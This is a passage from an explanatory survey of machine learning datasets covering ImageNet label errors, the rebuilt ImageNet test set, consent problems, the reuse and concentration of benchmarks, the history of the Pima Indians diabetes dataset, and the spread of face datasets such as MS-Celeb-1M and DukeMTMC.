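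The average error rate was at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick sketches. ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs had 2,916 errors, or 5.8%.

The method can't find a wrong label if the model predicts the same one, so experts also examined photographs that it had not flagged. They spent 67 seconds on each, compared with five seconds for the crowdworkers, and judged 16% of the labels wrong. From this, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that the true rate of label errors in ImageNet is closer to 20%.

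In roughly half of the cases behind the 20% figure, by the experts' breakdown, both the recorded label and the model's alternative were correct, because the photograph contained both things. Tsipras and colleagues had measured this fault, and whether it counts as an error depends on the task. Photographs with one plainly better label come to about 5%. The breakdown also helps explain how ImageNet's makers could report 99.7% accuracy. They checked whether the object was in the picture, so a photograph of a soldier labelled "pickelhaube" passes.

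Wrong labels are the easiest of these faults to repair. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the ImageNet validation data more carefully, allowing several labels per photograph and leaving some 3,500 photographs with none. Northcutt and colleagues later released corrected test sets.

### The rebuilt test set, and a correction to it

A rebuilt test set shows how much measured accuracy depends on how dataset makers select photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the original images. They kept to roughly the same years and gave at least ten workers the original instructions. Existing models' accuracy was still 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs.

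They had suspected that a decade of tuning models on one test set had fitted them to its particular photographs. In that case the newest models, which had had the most tuning, should have gained least on the new photographs. Instead the results lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

For each point gained on the old test, models gained slightly more than a point on the new one. Chance could not explain the drop either, since with 10,000 photographs it accounts for about one point. The new photographs were harder. Recht and colleagues then drew three test sets from the same pool of candidates, changing only how they used the workers' votes.

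| How they chose ten photographs per category | Average share of workers who accepted each photograph | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the spread of votes in the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Accept any photograph with at least 70% of votes | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the photographs with the most votes | 93% | +2.1 points |

The labels were correct in all three, but the choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, as large as the spread across nearly all the neural networks tested.

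The first row was still puzzling, because matching the votes should have made the new photographs about as hard as the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found the likely reason in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Each photograph received only about ten votes, so some got a high share by luck. The Flickr pool contained many poor matches, while earlier workers had already filtered the ImageNet photographs. A Flickr photograph with 75% of the votes was therefore more likely to be a mediocre match whose votes were lucky than an ImageNet photograph with the same share.

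In a simplified model of the process, Engstrom and colleagues show that n votes per photograph produce a mixture:

rebuilt set = [n / (n + k)] × intended set + [k / (n + k)] × raw pool

Here k depends on how the votes are spread in the pool. In their illustration k is 4, so with ten votes (n = 10) about 29% of the rebuilt set would look like the unfiltered pool. The mixture approaches the intended set as n grows but never quite reaches it.

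They then collected 40 votes per photograph. The original photographs averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the two sets had not matched. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. The comparison with five years of progress therefore greatly overstates how badly the models did.

The rebuilt ImageNet test set is not a very good example of the problems poor documentation causes, though Paullada and colleagues cite it as one. Recht and colleagues chose ImageNet partly because its makers had documented it carefully, and a fuller record would not have removed the noise in ten votes.

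### Whether the rankings survive

Many researchers care more about how models rank than about their exact scores. Models whose original accuracy ranged from 21% to 83% ranked in nearly the same order on the rebuilt test set. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models before and after removing the wrong labels they had found, and the overall ranking also held.

Northcutt and colleagues got a very different result on the 1,428 photographs for which workers had agreed on a better label. When the corrected labels replaced the originals, NASNet, a large model, fell from first of 34 to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small model, rose from last to first. If the share of such photographs rose from about 3% to 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake its larger relative, ResNet-50. Northcutt and colleagues infer that large models learn the labellers' habitual mistakes, and that smaller models may be the better choice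 where data are noisy.

The reversal may not mean so much. A ResNet-50 model had suggested the corrected labels and workers had accepted them, so models resembling ResNet-50 had an advantage on these photographs. Each model also had only one guess per photograph, so a model that matched the original label had to miss the corrected one, and some reversal was bound to happen. The extrapolation to noisier data also assumes that the additional mistakes would be of the same kind.

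Beyer and colleagues provide better evidence that ImageNet scores overstate progress. They relabelled the images and found that the gains of recent models were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the old ones, so part of the reported progress came from fitting patterns specific to the original labels. Still, the contest produced methods of lasting value. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that researchers adopted dropout and batch normalisation, two techniques for training neural networks, because they improved ImageNet scores.

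A few per cent of wrong labels can't much change the ranking of models whose scores are spread over 60 points. They matter more when the leading models score close together, as they do on many of the language-model benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes scores about 94%, and another model can beat it only by reproducing the errors. Error rates varied so widely across the ten datasets that benchmark makers can't assume ImageNet's rate applies to theirs, and they need to check their own answers.

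### Photographs taken without consent

A correctly labelled photograph can still show someone who never agreed to be in a dataset. In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) found pictures taken up women's skirts and voyeuristic beach pictures in the ImageNet contest data, many of them in categories such as "bikini". They could easily identify some of the women, including teachers and doctors, with a commercial face-search service. They withheld the details to avoid exposing anyone further.

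Some dataset makers rely on Creative Commons licences, which photographers use to let others reuse their work. Prabhu and Birhane call this a fallacy, because the licence deals with copyright and the person in the picture has not agreed to anything. Users have little reason to notice, because missing consent doesn't lower a model's score.

Nobody can realistically ask millions of strangers for consent after collecting their photographs. ImageNet's team instead located the faces, which appear in 17% of the photographs used in its contest, and in 2022 released a version that obscured them. Luccioni and Crawford report that models lost only a little accuracy on this version, so the faces were hardly needed for object recognition.

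Tiny Images, by contrast, was taken down. In 2006, its makers at MIT and New York University copied more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet, according to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*, and had a program download pictures for each. This produced 79 million images, each 32 pixels square. Prabhu and Birhane found racial slurs among the labels, and VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported that nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with one of them.

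The makers withdrew the dataset in the summer of 2020, after the press had reported on the study. In an apology quoted by The Next Web (2020), they explained that the images were too many and too small for people to inspect reliably. They asked others to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. But people had already made other datasets from it, including CIFAR-10, a popular benchmark of ten everyday categories. Northcutt and colleagues were still testing models on CIFAR-10 in 2021, and found wrong labels on only 0.5% of its test images. A derived dataset can therefore be accurately labelled even when its source was unfit to distribute.

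### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the target label in a dataset but has little to do with the task. Paullada and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from markers showing which hospital took the scan. This works as long as pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others, but fails at a new hospital.

Language datasets often contain shortcuts because of how people write the examples. In one common task, a model takes two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. If workers often write contradictions by adding "not", a model can predict "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains a negation, without using the first sentence.

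Researchers look for such shortcuts by withholding part of the input, as they did with the photographs in visual question answering. Models have also done well without essential input in reading comprehension, fact-checking and the analysis of arguments. Such a result shows that the dataset has a fault. To find out whether a model given the full input relies on the shortcut, researchers must also test it on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

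Ordinary test scores don't reveal shortcuts, because the same workers usually write both the training and test examples. Paullada and colleagues think better instructions and task designs would prevent many shortcuts, though removing all of them would be harder. Some of the dataset makers Zhao and colleagues interviewed had tried to avoid accidental correlations, but there are far too many possible ones to list.

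### Tasks that no dataset can represent

More careful collection could produce a sound dataset for identifying pneumonia or contradictions, but Paullada and colleagues argue that some tasks can't have one because the theory behind them is unsound. Their main example is predicting sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Other researchers audited a model trained on dating-profile pictures and found that it had learned stereotypical choices of grooming and self-presentation.

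The model did better than chance because the pictures contain information about how people present themselves on a dating site, which is much narrower than the task as described. Users miss this fault because a model that beats chance makes the task look possible, and the dataset then seems to support the theory.

Paullada and colleagues make the same criticism of a 2020 competition that asked entrants to rank students by IQ scores and grades, using only short answers the students had written in German. Writing may well correlate with test results to some extent, but that would not justify ranking individual students by their writing.

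Sometimes a dataset's labels are adequate for a more modest task. Crawford and Paglen discuss a 1998 dataset in which ten Japanese women make seven facial expressions, each labelled with an emotion or as neutral. The women were acting, so the labels record the expression each was imitating, not what she felt. The dataset could reasonably be used to recognise posed expressions, but not to read emotions. With sexual orientation, narrowing the description would leave a task that few people have good reason to do. Paullada and colleagues quote the advice to ask whether a task should be solved before asking whether it can be.

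## Use of datasets for tasks they were not made for

Researchers often reuse datasets for new tasks, and a dataset that is sound for one task can be faulty for another. Wrong breed labels, for example, are a serious problem for someone testing a dog breed classifier but hardly matter to someone who only needs photographs of dogs.

Much reuse repeats the test a dataset was made for, as when a laboratory runs a new image classifier on the ImageNet contest data. Other researchers keep a dataset's examples and add labels for a new task. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) gives the example of First Impressions, an audio-visual dataset. Its second version kept the recordings and added transcripts and an "interview" variable, to support research on models that can explain their decisions.

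Adoption means reusing a dataset for a task other than its original one, either by adding new labels or by importing the dataset unchanged. For example, ImageNet's photographs were labelled so that programs could learn to recognise objects, but people who build image generators regularly test their models on it. Adding labels makes somebody look at the examples again with the new task in mind, whereas nobody has to do so before importing a dataset unchanged.

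### Counting adoption in Papers With Code

The most detailed measurement of adoption is in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021). Two of its four authors, Denton and Hanna, had also worked on the survey by Paullada and colleagues. The study used Papers With Code, a public website that listed machine learning papers with their datasets and results. Volunteers added tasks and datasets, and software then searched for other papers that used them. In June 2021 the site had 4,384 datasets, linked to 60,647 papers.

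Koch and colleagues treated everyone working on a task, such as face recognition, as a community, and kept the 133 largest of the site's broad tasks. They excluded datasets that only their makers had used. They also dropped links between a paper and a dataset that had no task in common, because the software sometimes linked a paper just for mentioning a dataset's name several times. Some of the most popular datasets, including ImageNet, had no original task on record, so two of the researchers read the papers that introduced the 90 most used datasets and filled in the tasks by hand.

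To measure how unevenly a community spreads its work over datasets, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n × Σⱼ xⱼ)

Here n is the number of datasets the community uses and xᵢ is the number of times it has used dataset i. G is 0 if all the datasets get equal use and approaches 1 if one dataset out of many gets nearly all the use.

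Suppose a community has used three datasets 8, 1 and 1 times. The first differs from each of the others by 7, and the formula counts each pair in both directions, so the numerator is 4 × 7 = 28. The denominator is 2 × 3 × 10 = 60, which makes G about 0.47. With three datasets, G can't exceed 0.67 however unequal the use, so communities with few datasets would look more equal than they are. Koch and colleagues correct for this by multiplying G by n/(n − 1), which gives 0.70 here.

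By 2020 the median community had a corrected Gini of 0.60. A statistical model that adjusted for size, age and other lasting differences between communities estimated the rise from 2015 to 2020 at 0.113. The rise was slower in language tasks, but the estimate for those varied with the details of the model.

Koch and colleagues describe this as concentration on "fewer and fewer datasets", which is a stronger claim than a rising Gini can support. If a community uses five datasets 100 times each, the Gini is 0. If fifty new datasets are then released and used once each, the Gini rises to 0.83, even though the original five are used as often as before and still account for 91% of all use. Koch and colleagues checked their result with an entropy-based measure, but it would move in the same direction in this example. Part of the rise could therefore come from people publishing more datasets that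 hardly anyone else uses.

### Making datasets and using other people's

For adoption itself, Koch and colleagues calculated two proportions for each community:

adoption proportion = papers using datasets from other tasks / (papers using datasets from other tasks + papers using datasets from this task)

creation proportion = datasets made for this task / (datasets made for this task + datasets imported from other tasks)

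| Communities | Median adoption proportion | Median creation proportion |
|---|---|---|
| All 133 | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Methods, such as transfer learning | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Both columns can be high at once because the adoption proportion counts papers and the creation proportion counts datasets. If a community creates three datasets that are used in one paper each, and imports a fourth that is used in seven, its creation proportion is 75% and its adoption proportion is 70%. Most communities created more datasets than they imported, but used the imported ones more.

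Language researchers mostly worked with data made for their task. Koch and colleagues suggest this may be because text is easier to collect and label, or because the language communities, which were larger, were also more coherent, but they leave the question open. Image generation was near the other extreme, with only 7.49% of its papers using data made for the task. Only one of its most used datasets, a collection of faces called FFHQ, was designed for image generation.

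The study shows that adoption was common by 2021, but it did not establish a trend. Once the researchers split the data by year, many communities had no papers to count in some years, and the models showed no convincing rise or fall.

The level of adoption is also uncertain, because it depends on what counts as a separate task. When Koch and colleagues included all 269 broad tasks instead of the largest 133, median adoption rose from 57.8% to 69.7%. With every narrow task included it reached 100%, which they attributed to the tiny size of those communities. The site's volunteers had drawn up the list of tasks, so the figure partly reflects how finely they divided the field. The data also don't distinguish datasets given new labels from those imported unchanged, so we can't tell from them how often researchers skipped the relabelling.

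The study's other main finding is that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. Koch and colleagues credited each dataset to the institution of its paper's last author, which ignores collaborators elsewhere. With looser rules for cleaning the data, nine institutions accounted for more than half of the uses, and Princeton ranked first, presumably because of ImageNet.

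Papers With Code was a reasonable source for this, though its coverage was patchy. It included 59% of the papers from ten leading conferences between 2015 and 2020, and those papers had received 89% of the citations. It covered 39% of the 2015 papers but 69% of the 2020 papers, so comparisons over time are less reliable than the totals for 2021.

### Measurements since 2021

Meta, which owned Papers With Code, shut the site down in July 2025. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), written by a would-be successor, reports that the leaderboards are gone and that the old address leads to a list of trending papers run by the company Hugging Face. The data survive in Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, which has about 15,000 dataset records, more than three times as many as in June 2021. Researchers could probably use these records to extend the study by several years.

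A developer is also trying to rebuild the site. *Reviving Papers with Code*, the developer's account of the work, explains that AI agents read the papers and compile the leaderboards, and that one person checks the results. So far the new version covers only prominent papers, so it is a poor source for counting neglected datasets.

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 specialists review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 42.6% took at least some material from earlier benchmarks, and 7.7% took all their questions from another one. This suggests that building on older data is common in language research too, even though Koch and colleagues found relatively little adoption of datasets from other tasks there. The two results are compatible because a new benchmark can reuse questions for the same task.

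*Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) reviewed research that uses data about students to study how they learn. The 204 papers it covered used 172 open datasets, 116 of which had been published before. These datasets were used only 286 times in all, fewer than two times each on average. Two winners of a prize for datasets in the field were used six times each, and another winner was used once.

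Other recent counts show a similar long tail of rarely used datasets. *AgentExpt* (2025) linked 108,825 AI papers to 68,316 evaluation datasets, an average of fewer than five papers per dataset. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes research on systems that suggest films or products as using a few datasets widely and many others rarely. Most datasets can therefore have few users even when the overall rate of reuse is high.

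### The Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset

These counts leave out the people whose details are in the data. *Digital Natives* (Radin, 2017) traces one popular dataset back to them. Joanna Radin, a historian of medicine, had met a mathematician who was predicting manhole fires in New York for the electricity company Con Edison. The mathematician tested her algorithms on free, ready-made datasets, including one called Pima, which Radin recognised as the name of an Indigenous community in Arizona.

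Its members call themselves Akimel O'odham, or River People. They farmed with water from the Gila River until non-Native farmers upstream diverted it in the 1870s and 1880s. Famine followed, and the government sent canned and processed food. In the early twentieth century a visiting anthropologist reported only one case of diabetes in the community. By 1990 the Gila River reservation had the highest recorded rate of non-insulin-dependent diabetes of any geographically defined population. Members of the tribe have blamed the loss of their farming and the change in diet, while some researchers favoured a genetic explanation.

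In 1965 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a study that asked every resident of a reservation aged five or over to be examined about every two years. The researchers planned to study the residents for ten years and continued for more than forty. They learned a great deal about diabetes in general, but for decades they mainly observed. They began their first large prevention programme on the reservation only in 1996, and by about 2000 rates of diabetes and obesity there had not noticeably fallen.

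Researchers at the NIH and Johns Hopkins University used some of these records in 1988 to test ADAP, an early neural network. They chose 768 women aged 21 or over and used eight facts about each, such as blood pressure, number of pregnancies and a score for diabetes among her relatives. They trained the program on 576 women and had it predict which of the other 192 would develop diabetes within five years. In 1990 Vincent Sigillito of Johns Hopkins gave the data to the public UCI archive, which the graduate student David Aha and others had started in 1987.

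The dataset became a standard test for algorithms of all kinds. Aha told Radin that it suited people because the topic seemed important and the data came as a table of manageable size. By March 2017 the dataset's page had received nearly 260,000 views. TorchUncertainty, a library for studying how uncertain a model's predictions are, still has the dataset built in, according to its source code.

Users also inherited mistakes. The archive's index listed no missing values, but *PimaIndiansDiabetes*, the documentation for a version in the programming language R, notes that some of the women have a recorded blood pressure or body mass index of 0. These zeros evidently stand for measurements that nobody took. The R package includes a corrected version, but anyone who uses the original without checking trains a model that treats the zeros as real measurements.

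By the mid-1990s machine learning researchers were complaining about the whole archive. Lorenza Saitta told a workshop in 1995 that it let people publish dull papers reporting tiny improvements on existing algorithms. Such an improvement can mean little, since a lead of one percentage point on the original 192 Pima test cases comes from classifying about two more women correctly.

The mathematician's use of the Pima data would be hard to find in a count like that of Koch and colleagues, because the formal task, predicting diabetes from eight numbers, stayed the same. Only the reason for doing it changed, from forecasting a disease to finding out how well an algorithm works. The data themselves were not used to predict manhole fires.

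Radin objects that the community lost control of the data and saw little benefit from their reuse. The archive's website thanks the "donors", meaning the researchers who sent in the files. Radin does not report that the algorithm tests harmed any individual. The eight facts don't include the women's names, but the dataset's title identifies the community, so the group is not anonymous.

In 2009 the Gila River Indian Community passed an ordinance on health research that requires researchers applying for approval to address who will own the data and who will control later uses. Radin links the ordinance partly to researchers' reuse of tissue from other Indigenous communities without consent, so it was not simply a response to this dataset. Copies of the dataset keep appearing under other terms, such as the preprocessed copy in Yildirim (2022), *Pima-Indians-Diabetes-Dataset*, which is marked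 as public domain.

Nobody from the community agreed to talk to Radin, who regards refusing as their right. We therefore can't learn from her history what people at Gila River think about the benchmark, or whether they would have allowed it if asked. Her history does show that the study's participants had no say in whether their data became a benchmark.

### When a new use causes trouble

Adopting a dataset for a new task threatens validity when its examples or labels suit only the original task. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. If researchers use these questions to measure how well language models do mathematics in general, the scores are poor evidence about problems with large, awkward numbers.

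The same dataset can be adequate for one new use and inadequate for another. The Pima data are a reasonable, if small, test of whether a general-purpose algorithm can learn from a table. They would be a bad basis for a diabetes test meant for everyone, since they include only women from one community. Developers who test an image generator on ImageNet should allow for its many dog categories, because a generator that is good at dogs will look better overall than it is.

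Adding labels can fix a mismatch between the old labels and the new task, but it can't add kinds of example that the dataset lacks. Reuse is also a particular problem for language models, because questions that have been public for years are more likely to be in the training data, possibly with their answers. Bean and colleagues recommend making new data where possible. Otherwise, they want benchmark makers to explain what they changed and report how models perform on both the old and new versions.

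A high adoption rate doesn't show that a field has a validity problem. Koch and colleagues say so and decline to judge most of the patterns they found. Finding out would require checking a sample of adopted datasets against their new tasks, as Tsipras and colleagues checked ImageNet against its original task.

A dataset can be valid for a new task that the people recorded in it would have refused to support. New labels may improve its validity but leave those people worse off, for instance if the labels add judgements about a person's character. The risk is greater with faces, because a derived dataset may help someone build a system that identifies people.

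Asking for broader consent at the start is only a partial answer, because nobody in 1965 could have told a patient at Gila River that her blood pressure would one day help to test software for an electricity company. The community's ordinance instead requires researchers to go through a review board. This is slower, and the board may refuse, but it can consider uses that no one foresaw. Review works only while the board controls access, so it would do little about a dataset already copied across the internet.

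### The case for crowding onto a few datasets

Concentration is a separate issue from adoption, because a community can also concentrate on a dataset made for its own task. Koch and colleagues give several reasons why some concentration is healthy. Shared data let researchers compare results. Large datasets are expensive, and some, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars, are available to only a few institutions. When a rich institution pays for a dataset and gives it away, poorer groups can take part in research they could not have started themselves. A benchmark also needs many users before anyone can judge its quality. ImageNet's faults are well known because thousands of people depend on it, and few datasets with only two users will be examined as closely.

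Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) conclude in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* that nobody can tell which of these models is best, because researchers don't use a common set of tests. Developers train the models on satellite data and then adapt them to jobs such as mapping crops or floods. The 152 papers that Corley and colleagues examined used 401 different benchmarks, and the three most popular accounted for only 10.6% of all evaluations. More than a third of the papers used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

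The Gini coefficient for these benchmarks was 0.51, not far below the median of 0.60 that Koch and colleagues reported for 2020. The comparison is rough because the two studies sampled differently. But a field with almost no shared benchmarks can evidently have a fairly high Gini coefficient, so the coefficient is a poor guide to whether a field is too concentrated or not concentrated enough.

Sharing a dataset doesn't guarantee comparable results either. Corley and colleagues found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark, tested in the same general way. In most cases the scores agreed closely, but in 47 they differed by at least 5 points. One model, CROMA, scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another on a benchmark about cashew plantations. The papers probably differed in details they didn't report, so Corley and colleagues want a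 shared testing tool as well as shared data.

The main scientific argument against concentrating research on a few datasets is that researchers will tune their models to those datasets and mistake this for progress. Model rankings stayed stable on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, which is fairly reassuring on this point. But because the new test set was built by the same procedure, it leaves out the same things as the original, so the stable rankings offer less reassurance about how models handle them.

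Koch and colleagues also worry about the power of the institutions that make and fund datasets. Researchers gain credibility by doing well on a famous dataset, even when a less famous one would suit their problem better, and this raises the standing of the institution that made the famous one. Four of the eight most used face recognition datasets were funded solely by companies, the US military or the Chinese government. Such funders may plausibly influence which problems get attention, but Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this.

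In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) looked for the same pattern among language-model benchmarks. They scored each benchmark by its citations and its popularity on GitHub, then divided the score among its makers' institutions. The top three institutions held nearly half of the total, and this share showed no statistically significant change over time.

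These figures are rough, because Cebrian and colleagues used a language model to name each author's institution and did not merge different names for the same place. Their numbers are also inconsistent. They report a sum of squared shares, a common measure of concentration, of 0.042, but the top institution's 31% share would alone bring it to at least 0.096. The general pattern agrees with the twelve institutions in the earlier study, but the exact shares deserve little weight.

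It is less clear how to reduce concentration. In a simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, a small but steady supply of new benchmarks was enough to break up the dominance of old ones. But researchers already publish new benchmarks constantly, and concentration has not clearly fallen, so the simulation probably leaves out something important. Koch and colleagues observe that most communities already make plenty of datasets and then neglect them, and recommend substantial funding for people at less wealthy institutions to make good ones. That would widen the range of people who make datasets, but it would not ensure that researchers use them.

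Corley and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that every paper in satellite research report results on a small common set of benchmarks and add others that fit its claims. The common set would keep models comparable, and the additional tests would give researchers a reason to use data made for their own task.

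## What happened to three face datasets after release

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) follows three datasets through nearly a thousand research papers to show what became of each, which field-wide counts of reuse can't do. The Princeton University researchers began with 54 datasets for recognising faces or people, each with at least 100 citations. They chose Labeled Faces in the Wild because it was heavily cited and old enough to have a history. They added MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, the two most cited datasets that had been withdrawn by their makers.

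### The people in the pictures

A group at the University of Massachusetts released Labeled Faces in the Wild in 2007. According to its website, the dataset contains 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, each labelled with the person's name. The photographs came from news articles on Yahoo, whereas most earlier face datasets came from laboratories. The task is face verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

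MS-Celeb-1M is much larger. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it at Microsoft, as they describe in *MS-Celeb-1M*. They ranked the real people in Freebase, a public database of facts, by how often each was mentioned on the web, and kept the top million. They then collected about 10 million pictures of the 100,000 most mentioned. (Peng and colleagues give 10,000 people, which must be a slip.) A model had to name the person in a picture and link the face to the right database entry, because different people can share a name, as the actress Anne Hathaway and Shakespeare's wife do.

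Guo and colleagues wanted to help university researchers, who had nothing like the private collections at Facebook and Google. They used the word "celebrity" loosely. By their own count, more than 90% of the million people appeared in fewer than 30 web documents each. Microsoft distributed only the names of the 900,000 less prominent people so that researchers could find pictures of them.

DukeMTMC consists of video from eight cameras on Duke University's campus in North Carolina. *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019), an article in the student newspaper The Chronicle, reports that researchers filmed for 85 minutes on a day in March 2014, when they knew students would be walking between classes. The video has more than 2 million frames and shows about 2,000 people. The researchers published the dataset in 2016 as a test for programs that follow several people from one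 camera to another.

Duke's ethics board had approved filming in a defined indoor space, with the data available only on request, but the researchers filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, apologised in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the newspaper. His group had put up posters at every entrance to the area, with contact details for anyone who wanted their data erased, and nobody got in touch. The lack of requests is weak evidence of consent, because nobody knows how many passers-by read the posters or understood that the footage would be public.

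### What Harvey, LaPlace and the Financial Times reported

Adam Harvey, a researcher in Berlin, and the technologist Jules LaPlace investigated these datasets for the MegaPixels project, which Harvey (2021) later continued as the website Exposing.ai. They collected papers that cited a dataset, checked that each paper had used it, and mapped the institutions involved. The Financial Times worked with Harvey on an investigation in April 2019, and The Irish Times reprinted it as *Who's using your face?*.

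*Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021) reports that a search for "journalist" in the biographies of people in MS-Celeb-1M found 798 people and 69,219 pictures. The list of names without pictures included critics of surveillance such as Shoshana Zuboff and Trevor Paglen, who had criticised ImageNet's categories of people. Researchers at a laboratory run jointly by the Chinese company SenseTime and a Hong Kong university used those names as search queries and gathered about 7 million pictures of another 285,000 people.

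*Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set* (The Irish Times, 2019) lists IBM, Nvidia, Hitachi, Alibaba, SenseTime and Megvii among the companies that had used MS-Celeb-1M. SenseTime and Megvii supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities were tracking and interning Uighurs and other Muslims. People the Financial Times contacted had not known they were in the dataset. One of them, the technology writer Adam Greenfield, said he was "in no sense a public person".

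DukeMTMC had spread just as widely. The Chronicle cites a count by Harvey and LaPlace that attributes 143 of the verified citations (47.8%) to institutions in China and 57 to institutions in the United States. The users included SenseTime, Megvii and two Chinese military universities. *Duke MTMC Dataset* (Harvey, 2021) also lists work that the US Department of Homeland Security supported or carried out.

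These citations are good evidence that a company's researchers tested methods on the data, but they don't establish that any police system was trained on it. A Duke spokesman said the university could not know how people had used the downloads.

Tomasi wrote that the group had never worked on face recognition and had no interest in identifying people. But Peng and colleagues note that the makers had designed their performance measures for applications such as "sports, security, or surveillance". Harvey therefore argues that surveillance companies used the dataset much as its makers intended. The problems at Duke came from filming people without their agreement, from a purpose that was always close to surveillance, and from later reuse.

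Duke took the DukeMTMC website down on 25 April 2019, and Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M at about the same time. Microsoft told the Financial Times that a former employee had run the site and that it had closed "because the research challenge is over". Neither institution asked people to stop using the data.

### Coding 946 papers

In December 2020, Peng and colleagues used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to find papers that cited any of the three datasets or their better-known derivatives (datasets derived from them and models trained on them). For each dataset, they sampled 20% of the papers, up to 400, spread over the years of publication. One of them read each sampled paper and recorded which dataset or model it had used, if any.

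| | Labeled Faces in the Wild | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 7,732 | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers sampled | 400 | 276 | 275 |
| Derived datasets found | 20 | 8 | 7 |
| Types of trained model found | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A few papers fell into more than one sample, so the samples contain 946 different papers. Fewer than half had clearly used the data or a derivative, so counting citations alone would have greatly overstated use. The published totals for MS-Celeb-1M (179 papers) and DukeMTMC (114) seem to be swapped, because the itemised uses add up to 113 for MS-Celeb-1M and 185 for DukeMTMC.

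The counts are lower bounds for use in research because Semantic Scholar doesn't cover every paper and the search started only from derivatives with at least 100 citations. Companies and governments that used the data without publishing anything don't appear. The three datasets were also unusually popular, and two had already caused a scandal, so the results may not apply to ordinary datasets.

### How derivatives raise new concerns

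Peng and colleagues examined all 41 derivatives and identified four ways a derivative can raise concerns that the original dataset did not. The categories overlap, and a derivative can fall into one without anyone having done wrong.

The most common category was datasets that supported a new application, which made up 21 of the 41 derived datasets. DukeMTMC-ReID, for example, consists of images of pedestrians cropped from the Duke video. It is a benchmark for person re-identification, in which a program takes a picture of someone from one camera and has to find that person in pictures from other cameras. The sampled papers used it 142 times and the original only 14 times. Its makers seem to have produced it automatically from the original's annotations, which takes far less work than filming and labelling new video.

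Another re-identification benchmark made from the same video, *DukeMTMC4ReID*, attributes the growth of this research to its use in security and surveillance. Still, a program that follows someone across eight cameras already has to recognise them again, so the new application was close to the old one. SMFRD is a clearer example of a new use. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its makers added face masks to the photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild, which the makers of the original could hardly have foreseen in 2007. Critics object that recognising masked faces threatens the privacy of people who cover their faces to avoid being identified.

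Pre-trained models are a separate concern because developers can use them without seeing the photographs. Peng and colleagues found six types of model commonly trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and 21 GitHub repositories that had released such models. These models can recognise faces without further training.

Seven derivatives added new annotations. Four labelled people's gender, three their race or ethnicity, and two other attributes such as "attractiveness". Racial Faces in the Wild, made from MS-Celeb-1M, serves a good purpose by testing whether face recognition works equally well for different groups. But Harvey reports that its makers sorted people into four racial groups by uploading their faces to a service owned by Megvii, a surveillance company. A program thus assigned racial labels to people who had never agreed to be in the original dataset, and Megvii may have received their pictures.

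The remaining derivatives made smaller changes. Five removed wrongly labelled pictures from MS-Celeb-1M, and another five aligned, cropped or turned the faces in Labeled Faces in the Wild. One of the latter, *Labeled Faces in the Wild-a*, contains the same photographs with the faces aligned by commercial software. The alignment made recognition programs more accurate. Peng and colleagues ask whether cleaning removes more pictures of some groups than of others, and whether alignment works equally well for everyone. They did not test either question, so these are possible problems that still need checking.

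### Licence terms lost along the way

Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited users from distributing the data or derivatives, so people who published derivatives appear to have broken it. Only 3 of the 21 repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M kept the non-commercial term.

Peng and colleagues describe the other 18 as having commercial licences, but their appendix shows that only nine had permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, that allow commercial use. The other nine had no licence, which doesn't give anyone permission to sell a product based on them, though a developer might assume it does.

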